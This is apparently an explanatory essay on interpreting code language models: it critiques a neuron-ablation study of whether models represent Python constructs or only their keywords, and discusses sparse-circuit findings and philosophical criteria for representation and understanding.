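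For example, suppose the 72 import neurons have values of about 0.8 on the concept prompts and 0.3 on the checker prompts. Ablation then removes a vector of length √72 × 0.8, or 6.8, on the concept prompts and 2.5 on the checker prompts. If the damage depends only on the length of the change, Δ will be negative even if these neurons carry no information specific to imports. Random neurons don't have this built-in difference, so they are not an adequate control.

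We could instead remove a random vector of the same length as the one the ablation removes from each prompt. If Δ for `Import` were still about −0.054, the result would be due to the selection.

Setting a neuron to its mean value would also help. A neuron might be close to 0.6 on nearly all Python code, including loops, but drop to 0.4 on Wilam's short checker prompts. It would then count as concept-only at the 0.5 threshold. Zero ablation lowers its activation by about 0.6 on every loop and gives later layers a value they rarely receive. Mean ablation sets it to about 0.6, so nothing changes on the loops, which is the correct result because the neuron carries no information about them.

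The choice of target token also matters, because the same disturbance changes the log-probability of an uncertain prediction more than that of a confident one. Wilam doesn't say what the targets were. Suppose that an ablation lowers the target's score (the number the model converts into a probability) by 0.1 in every prompt. With two possible tokens, a 50% prediction falls to 47.5% and a 95% prediction to 94.5%, so the log-probabilities change by −0.051 and −0.005. If the concept prompts started at 50% and the checker prompts at 95%, this difference alone would make Δ −0.046. If the concept prompts were the more predictable ones, the bias would go the other way. Publishing the starting probabilities would show which case applies.

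### A double dissociation needs two kinds of damage

Wilam calls the test a double dissociation, a term from the study of patients with brain damage. It means that one patient loses ability A but keeps B, while another loses B but keeps A. The pair is more informative than either patient alone, since a single patient may have lost A only because A is harder.

Wilam's test lacks a counterpart to the second patient. The random set is a useful control, but nobody expects ablating it to hurt performance on the checker prompts in particular. The token-only neurons would be the natural choice for that counterpart. If they respond to the keyword and the model uses them, ablating them should hurt performance more on the checker prompts than on the concept prompts.

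It would also help to cross the constructs:

| | Harm to import statements | Harm to while loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the import neurons | large | small |
| Ablate the while-loop neurons | small | large |

The entries are what we would expect if each set of neurons served its own construct. Disabling a set that the model needs for all complete statements would harm its performance on both constructs, and Wilam's test couldn't distinguish such a set from one for imports. This matters especially for `Import` and `Assert`, because Wilam found that they belong to the same cluster and so use similar neurons.

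The test covers one of the four combinations of model and language. Wilam says that it doesn't extend to DeepSeek or to Rust, but claims more broadly in the abstract that ablation and probes "confirm that the extracted circuits are functional". Testing DeepSeek would require ablating several layers at once, because its masks grow steadily and have no clear peak. Qwen on Rust could be tested with the existing design, and the ablations and probes together took only about two hours of computing. There are also no results for most of the 24 Python constructs with keywords. Wilam reports no measurable effect where there were fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons, even though a probe could still tell the prompts apart.

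The *Atlas2x2* release contains Wilam's ablation results and the code that produced them, so other researchers can check some of the details the paper leaves out.

### Older doubts about learning from damage

A better version of the test might give a perfect double dissociation, but brain researchers have long argued about how much that would prove.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to some of its connections did more harm to abstract words, such as "truth", and damage to others did more harm to concrete words, such as "chair". In a patient study, this would suggest that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word. But in the network, both kinds went through the same two sets of connections, one that got from spelling to a rough meaning and another that cleaned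 that meaning up. Concrete words benefited more from the cleaning up because their meanings were richer.

Likewise, ablating one set of neurons in Qwen could harm imports and ablating another could harm loops, even if both constructs use both sets. Import statements might depend more on a general signal, such as one for the start of a statement.

Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same part of the network. Their effects varied enough that drawing conclusions from a single patient is risky. The same concern applies to Wilam's random sets, since two large ones in neighbouring layers gave +0.066 and −0.066.

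Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a similar exercise on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They removed its transistors one at a time, and some removals stopped one game but left the other two running. Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and the games depend on different combinations of these jobs. It would therefore be wrong to apply the usual logic and conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game.

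We know what the transistors do because we know how they are connected. To explain a neuron in the same way, we would trace its connections back to the tokens it depends on and forward to the prediction it changes.

### Tracing a circuit to the tokens it reads

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models to make this possible. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each part of the model connects to few others. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, with every other part frozen at its mean value over the training data. Their target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

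They then did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which severely damaged performance. Wilam's ablation resembles only this second test, because it tests whether the model gets worse without certain neurons, not what those neurons could do by themselves.

The simplest circuit closes strings. After `print("hello`, the model has to predict `")`, and after `print('hello` it has to predict `')`. This takes information from several tokens back, so the circuit uses attention. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value:

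output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

The string-closing circuit has three steps:

1. The first MLP block reads the opening token, `("` or `('`, and sets the two quotation-mark neurons described earlier, one that detects any opening mark and one whose sign gives the type.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the other signal as its value. Its query at the last position is a positive constant. Most of the weight therefore goes to the opening quotation mark, and the head copies the type of that mark to the last position.
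3. A positive result raises the probability of `")`, and a negative one raises the probability of `')`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that these connections are enough to do the task when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails without them. Gao and colleagues also tested individual claims about the circuit. For example, fixing the query at a constant for all text raised the model's average loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero, so treating the query as a constant is a reasonable simplification.

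We know much more about this signal than about Wilam's import neurons, because we know that it comes from one of two tokens and changes one prediction. But the finding covers only strings that open right after a parenthesis, which the task uses because the tokenizer always keeps `("` and `('` as single tokens. The model might close other strings, such as the one in `x = "hello`, in some other way.

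The channel that the attention head writes to is also relevant to checker prompts, because a later neuron could use it to stay inactive on Wilam's string prompts without representing any construct. On ordinary code, the channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. However, the head belongs to a different model from the one in the May study. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* lists the head's model as `csp_yolo1`, an older model with 118 million parameters, and the head is in layer 10, while the May study's model has only 8 layers.

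### Making a return statement look like a while loop

In another task, the model has to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. Both lines end in the same token, so the model can only succeed by using earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues tested whether altering the channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except` would change the prediction.

They did this in a dense model with four layers. Alongside it they had trained a sparse model and a set of bridges, which convert the activations of one model into those of the other. The intervention worked as follows:

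1. Record the channel in the sparse model on a prompt that ends in `while True` and on one that ends in `return True`, and calculate the difference.
2. Use the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's activations.
3. Run the dense model on the `return True` prompt and add the change, at a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full difference).

The probability of a colon rose as the strength increased. The text still contained `return`, but the model's prediction moved towards the one for a while loop. The same method worked better for quotation marks. Changing the channel for the type of mark steeply raised the probability of a single quotation mark after a double-quoted string.

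This comes close to the construct-only input that standard Python doesn't allow. The word "while" is absent, but the researchers supply the internal signal it normally produces. The result is evidence that the dense model uses such a signal, rather than only looking back at the keyword, when choosing between a colon and a new line.

However, this channel marks lines that will need a colon and is not specific to while loops. Gao and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a partial edit, since the colon's probability rose less steeply than in the task with quotation marks. The experiment also doesn't test whether the signal depends on the keyword. On ordinary code, the word `while` at the start of a line could be the only thing that sets the signal.

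### A bracket counter that ignores comments

The third circuit, the bracket counter, is in the same model that Wilam studied. The May study used the weights released as `openai/circuit-sparsity`, which OpenAI's model card identifies as `csp_yolo2`, the bracket-counting model.

The task is to close a list. After `[5, 3`, the model should predict `]`. After `[[5, 3`, it should predict `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

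1. The token `[` sets three channels of the residual stream, which together mark an open bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 reads this mark. Its query is nearly zero, so it gives every position the same weight and simply averages the mark over the text so far. It writes the average to another channel as a measure of nesting depth.
3. An attention head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. The model also has an attention sink, a fixed amount that competes with the real positions for weight. A small depth can't overcome it, but a large one can, so the head is active only in nested lists. Its output raises the probability of `]]`.

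If k of the n tokens so far are open brackets, the depth signal is proportional to k/n. This is a poor way to count, and the formula tells us when it should fail. Here is an example with invented token counts, in which the model predicts `]]` if k/n is above 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets (k) | Tokens (n) | k/n | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.13 | `]`, correct |
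| Nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | `]]`, correct |
| Comment with an open bracket, then a flat list | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |

The complete model makes both mistakes, as described earlier. Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect of length in the complete model as well as in the circuit.

The comment prompt is a checker prompt for lists because it has an extra `[` that doesn't start a list. Wilam's checker prompts show whether a neuron is active when the construct is absent. The comment prompt also shows why this happens and what the model then gets wrong. The signal responds to the token `[` wherever it occurs, and no part of the circuit responds to the hash sign, which marks the bracket as part of a comment.

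The published circuit doesn't subtract closing brackets. If the circuit is complete, a finished list on an earlier line should also raise the depth signal, and enough finished lists might make the model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Anyone with the released weights could check this in a few minutes.

The bracket counter also strengthens the earlier doubt about constructs without a keyword, where Wilam takes the neurons to reflect the construct itself. A list comprehension starts with the same `[` as a list, and the counter's signal is in the residual stream that Wilam's neurons read from. A neuron could therefore be active on every comprehension because it reads the counter, in which case it would be responding to a token. We don't know whether any of Wilam's neurons do this.

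An on/off mask would also discard this signal's magnitude, which encodes depth. In Gao and colleagues' plot for nested lists, the depth channel ranges from about 0.1 to 0.28, depending on the list's length. It would never count as active at Wilam's highest threshold, 0.5, and would count as active in both flat and nested lists at the lowest, 0.001. At 0.1, the result would depend partly on the list's length. Wilam's recordings don't include this signal, but an MLP block that stored depth as a magnitude would cause the same problem.

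### How far to trust a traced circuit

A search for a small circuit can select parts that are able to do the task even if the full model doesn't rely on them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, raises this concern. The author reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but also found evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations".

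This objection is weaker against the bracket counter than against most circuits, because the circuit's description correctly predicted mistakes that the search hadn't optimised for. If the full model counted brackets in some more sensible way, a longer list shouldn't have caused those mistakes. The string-closing circuit has less support of this kind.

Gao and colleagues describe themselves as "reasonably confident" about the bracket counter, which they simplified by hand. For example, they removed a second attention layer that strengthens the depth signal and scaled up the first to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP units that contribute to the task.

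Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. If a part of the model is irrelevant to a task, we should be able to set it to any value it takes on other text, not only its average. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this stricter condition much harder to satisfy.

A circuit for one task can also show only some of what its components do. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier findings that the same component can have different functions on different inputs. A channel that measures list depth in this task might do something else in a function definition.

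Comparing matched prompts can miss parts of a circuit that handle what the prompts share. The model from the May study has another circuit, which determines whether the model follows a variable with `.add` or `+=`. If an earlier line is `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()`. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copy its type. A common method called activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from its matched partner. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change the name and misses the part of the circuit that copies it, though mean ablation finds that part. The matched loop prompts proposed earlier share most of their words on purpose, so patching between them would show how the model tells a loop from a comprehension, but not what it does with the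 loop variable that both contain.

### Tracing the neurons for a construct

Some of the 20 tasks listed by Gao and colleagues can help test whether a model represents a construct or only its keyword. In one, the model has to predict whether a colon follows an `if` condition. The answer depends on whether the `if` starts a statement or belongs to a conditional expression such as `go() if ready else wait()`, and the keyword is the same in both. In another, the model has to choose between `in` and a colon, depending on whether the loop is a `for` or a `while` loop. This task is less useful because the keyword alone gives the answer.

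The `if` task could connect the two lines of research. Some of the nodes in Gao and colleagues' circuits are the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, and these are exactly what Wilam calls neurons. We could extract the circuit for this task from the model in the May study and compare it with the concept-only neurons for `If`:

- If some of those neurons are in the circuit, we can follow their connections back to see whether they read only the word `if` and its place in the line, or also the expression before it.
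- If none are, the model doesn't need them to tell the two uses apart. They may still matter for another task, such as indenting the body.

OpenAI has released its pruned circuits along with the models, so part of this work may already be done.

Circuits are harder to trace in Qwen and DeepSeek because nearly all their weights are nonzero and every part connects to every other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) traces circuits through the MLP neurons of ordinary models without training a sparse one. It estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients, which measure how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the output. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's answer. One could start a similar search in Qwen with a prediction that depends on the construct, such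 as whether `in` follows the loop variable, and then check how many of the neurons found are in Wilam's set of 44 `for`-loop neurons.

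## What the results say about understanding

In the May study, Wilam writes that a model's apparent understanding is shallow if it only matches the keyword token, but that separate neurons responding to the construct would suggest "a deeper structural encoding". The study also describes the concept fraction as measuring "how much of a circuit reflects structural understanding versus surface pattern-matching".

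The concept fraction measures how easily we can separate two sets of active neurons, and a construct may be easy to separate because it is simple. At layer 5 of the sparse model, the group containing `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, has a concept fraction more than three times as high as the group containing loops. It would be strange to conclude that the model understands statements like `pass` three times as well as it understands loops.

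### A rule that passes the test

This function separates ordinary for loops from all five kinds of checker prompt:

```python
def looks_like_loop(line):
    return line.lstrip().startswith("for ")
```

A simple rule could skip the indentation and check whether the line starts with "for" and a space. It would accept `for name in names:` and reject `msg = "wait for results"`, `x = 42 # for`, `format_name = "csv"`, `{"for": True}` and `print("for now")`, without having to recognise quotation marks. A neuron that computed something similar would count as concept-only, so a positive result rules out a detector of the bare word but not a detector of the word in a particular setting.

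This function would give the wrong answer for a loop quoted in a docstring or a comprehension spread over several lines. We can fix it by skipping strings and comments and treating everything inside a pair of brackets as part of one line, as Python's lexer already does. The fixed rule makes no mistakes on valid Python, because every for loop starts a line in this extended sense and the `for` in a comprehension never does, since an expression comes before it inside the same brackets.

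This puts a limit on what harder checker prompts can achieve. If a neuron passes all of them, no further prompt in valid Python can tell us whether it responds to the loop or to "for" at the start of such a line, because the two always occur together. (Soft keywords such as `match` are different, since the lexer can't identify their role.)

The rule identifies only whether a loop is present. It doesn't identify the loop variable, where the values come from or where the body ends. To find out whether a model represents more than the loop's presence, we have to test for those parts directly or remove the keyword.

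### Why a failed test proves little

Even if every neuron active on for loops is also active when "for" appears in a string, the model might still represent loops. The representation could be spread over many neurons that each activate too weakly to pass the threshold, or located at a token the test doesn't cover.

The model may also divide code up differently from Python's grammar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a similar case in Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers first trained linear probes to read from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing, and the probes did badly. Later researchers trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent,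 and these probes were almost perfect. Likewise, a code model might represent "this block repeats" and "this line needs a colon" without a separate signal for the `for` loop.

Shared neurons are not evidence against a concept. Suppose that 70% of the occurrences of "for" in a model's training code start loops. The word is good evidence of a loop, so a neuron that tracks how likely a loop is should become more active whenever the word appears. If the model only partly accounts for quotation marks, this neuron might have a value of 0.95 when "for" starts a loop and 0.55 when it appears in a string. A threshold of 0.5 would put the neuron in both the loop mask and the string mask.

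For some prompts, it isn't a mistake for the neurons to be active on a loop that Python won't run. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns a distinction only if it helps predict the next token. After `for row in rows:` in a docstring, the most likely next line is an indented body, just as in live code. Python treats the quoted loop as plain text, but the model still has to predict that text, so it makes sense for it to use the same neurons for both. The only other thing it needs to keep track of is the docstring, so that it can predict the closing quotation marks.

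Recognising a construct by its keyword also doesn't imply a shallow understanding of it. Programmers scanning a file for loops look for the keyword too. Whether they understand loops depends on what they know about a loop once they find it, which a divergence test doesn't measure.

### What each pattern of results supports

Suppose we have found a group of neurons that are active on ordinary for loops. The table lists some patterns of results they might produce in the other tests, and the strongest claim each pattern supports. We assume the prompts match in other respects, including the final token.

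| Strings and comments | Comprehensions | Loops with an invented keyword | Ablation or editing | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | inactive | not tested | The model tells the token "for" from other tokens |
| inactive | not tested | not tested | not tested | It tells some uses of the token apart by their surroundings |
| inactive | active | inactive | not tested | It identifies `for` as live code |
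| inactive | inactive | inactive | not tested | It identifies `for` where a loop starts |
| inactive | inactive | active | no effect | Its activations carry information about loops that doesn't depend on the usual word |
| inactive | inactive | active | ablation makes the model confuse loops with other constructs | It represents for loops and uses this to predict code |
| inactive | inactive | active | changing the collection it represents changes the predicted result to match | It represents what a for loop does |

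Wilam's published results for the `for` loop support only the claim in the second row. The July study added an ablation, but the effect for `for` was marginal. Even a large effect wouldn't show whether the neurons respond to the keyword or the construct, because a model can also use a detector for "for" at the start of a line. The neurons that Python and Rust loops share don't show this either, since both languages spell the keywords the same way.

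Some models did work out the results of short programs in which an unfamiliar symbol replaced `while`. That is better evidence that a model can handle what a loop does. But the researchers examined only the models' answers, so we can't connect this ability to any particular neurons.

### When an activation represents a loop

The table uses the word "represents" without defining it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

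- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding tests the first criterion with a probe. Let Z be whether the prompt contains a for loop, and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

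Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty after. The probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations must carry at least H(Z) minus the loss in information about Z. If half the prompts contain a loop, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about loops. But as with Wilam's probes, the information could equally be about quotation marks, so meeting this criterion is weak evidence by itself.

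To test the second criterion, we have to remove the information about loops, leave other information roughly as it was, and check that the model's output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding gives an example from English. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both should move to about 50%. If the model switches to "was" and "were" instead, we have interfered with something else.

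Suppose a code model gives a colon 90% probability after `for x in rows` because the line starts a loop. If an ablation removes only the information about whether this is a loop or a comprehension, the model should split its probability between a colon and a closing bracket. If the lost probability goes to unrelated tokens, the ablation has done some other kind of damage. Wilam reports only how much the target's probability changed, so the ablation results can't distinguish these cases. Recording which tokens gained probability would help. So would training probes for other properties, such as indentation and nesting depth, and checking that the ablation doesn't change their predictions.

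We can't keep other properties fixed when they always occur together with the one we are testing. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which property the activations represent. For example, on valid Python, there may be no fact about whether a neuron represents "for loop" or "`for` at the start of a line, ignoring breaks inside brackets". Testing the model on an invented keyword would separate these two properties.

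The third criterion changes how we should interpret a response to a checker prompt. If the supposed loop neurons are active on a multi-line comprehension cut off after `for x in rows`, before the closing bracket, they may be keyword detectors working correctly, or they may be wrongly representing a loop. In the second case, the error should affect the output, for example by making the model predict a colon. Harding's test is to correct the activations and see whether the output improves. Here, that means shifting them until the probes identify a comprehension, then checking whether the colon becomes less likely and a legal continuation more likely. If both happen, the neurons had misrepresented the comprehension as a loop, so they do represent loops.

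Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing a loop always meant carrying the information that a loop is present, no model could mistake a comprehension for a loop. For code models, allowing for errors seems better, since we want to explain their failures as well as their successes.

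Harding asks what components of a model represent, not what the model as a whole understands. The paper doesn't present its criteria as a complete theory of representation. Meeting all three criteria would justify saying that some neurons represent for loops, but we would need a further argument to conclude that the model understands them.

### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer such an argument, starting from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts and aspects are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding. In conceptual understanding, the model has a feature that unifies the different forms in which a thing appears. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. In principled understanding, it has learned a rule that connects many facts.

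Their main example of the first grade is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive, since it was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. It was also specific, because its strongest activity occurred only when the input involved the bridge. Raising it to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature was causally effective.

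Checker prompts test specificity. Sensitivity is harder to test in Python because every for loop contains the word `for`, so Wilam's concept prompts vary the names and surroundings but never the form of the loop. A result comparable to the bridge result would be a feature active on `for row in rows:`, on the same loop in a language with a different keyword, and on the English instruction "do this once for every row". Amplifying the feature should also make the model write loops where it otherwise wouldn't.

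State-of-the-world understanding of a loop would include facts such as that looping over a Python dictionary gives its keys. It would also include keeping track of values while the program runs:

```python
total = 0
for x in [2, 3]:
    total += x
```

A model with this kind of understanding would represent `total` as 5 after the loop. Othello-GPT represented its board in a comparable way. When researchers changed a disc in its activations, it predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. An equivalent test for code would change the represented list from `[2, 3]` to `[2, 4]` and check whether the model now predicts 6. Wilam's method doesn't test for anything like this. Silva and colleagues came closer when they found that a coding model's residual stream encodes properties of a program as it changes, although their finding wasn't about loops.

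The main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 (after reaching 112, the count starts again at 0). It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the new sums right, and researchers found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle. A model with a similar understanding of loops could predict the result of `for i in range(n): total += 3` for values of `n` it had never seen. It could add 3 × n to the starting value, which works for every `n` from zero up, without imitating Python step by step.

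So a perfect result in Wilam's test would support the specificity part of the lowest grade, but it wouldn't apply to everything the model does with loops. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model can combine sophisticated mechanisms with crude shortcuts. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. A code model could likewise predict the colon from the word at the start of the line and still use a detailed representation of the loop to choose a variable name in the body. The question of whether a model understands loops therefore has to be about a particular prediction, because the model may use a shortcut for some predictions even if it understands loops when making others.

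### Whether internal structure is enough

Evidence about a model's internal structure counts against some sceptical views more than others. The simplest sceptical view is that language models are like Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that appears intelligent because it looks up every reply in a huge table. If a model's answers come from a circuit that also works on new inputs, they don't come from a table of stored replies.

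Beckmann and Queloz discuss a harder objection. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable classifier could find them in its calculations. Nobody would say the model understands jet streams. Similarly, a probe might find `for` loops in a code model that doesn't understand them.

They give three replies for Othello-GPT. First, linear probes can read the board, so the information is in a simple form. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the internal arrangement resembles the real board. Third, editing the represented board changes the predicted moves. For loops, the first reply is weak because linear probes can read quotation marks just as easily. The second would require activations that mirror the parts of a loop and how they fit together. Even then, some caution is needed, because researchers found a faint board-like arrangement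 even with random projections of the moves. The third reply is the strongest, but we don't yet have a comparable experiment for loops.

Grindrod (2026) makes a related point about word meaning in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared set of columns. But we would learn only about the font and the paper from these columns, and nothing about what the words mean. So even if we can rebuild a model's activations from a set of features, those features needn't be parts of a word's meaning.

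A universal mask, a set of neurons active on every for loop, may be a real regularity in the activations without being part of what "for loop" means to the model. Grindrod accepts that features with a clear interpretation suggest more than a regularity, but a feature can be given an interpretation on too little evidence. In Grindrod's random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B, one at layer 5 has the description "occurrences of the 'namespace' keyword in code", and one at layer 12 has a description about conditional statements. Without a divergence test, we can't tell whether this is progress from keywords to constructs, because the layer 12 feature may be responding to the word "if".

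Grindrod thinks language models capture meaning holistically, through the relations between words. If we extend this to code, no set of neurons could be the concept of a for loop by itself. To test for the concept, we would have to examine how the model relates for loops to while loops, comprehensions, collections and `break`.

Python's own parser is a good test case for all these positions. It identifies every for loop correctly, stores its variable, collection and body, and passes them to the rest of Python, which uses them to run the program. Few people would say that the parser understands loops, even though it does better than any code model when judged by structure and use alone.

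One could accept that a parser understands loops in a thin sense. Or one could say that understanding requires abilities the parser lacks, such as recognising a loop in another language, connecting it with an English description, or noticing that a program needs one. The second option fits better with the idea that understanding allows us to deal with new situations. If it is right, strings and comments are a poor test of understanding, because the parser handles them perfectly. New keywords, translations and descriptions would be better tests.
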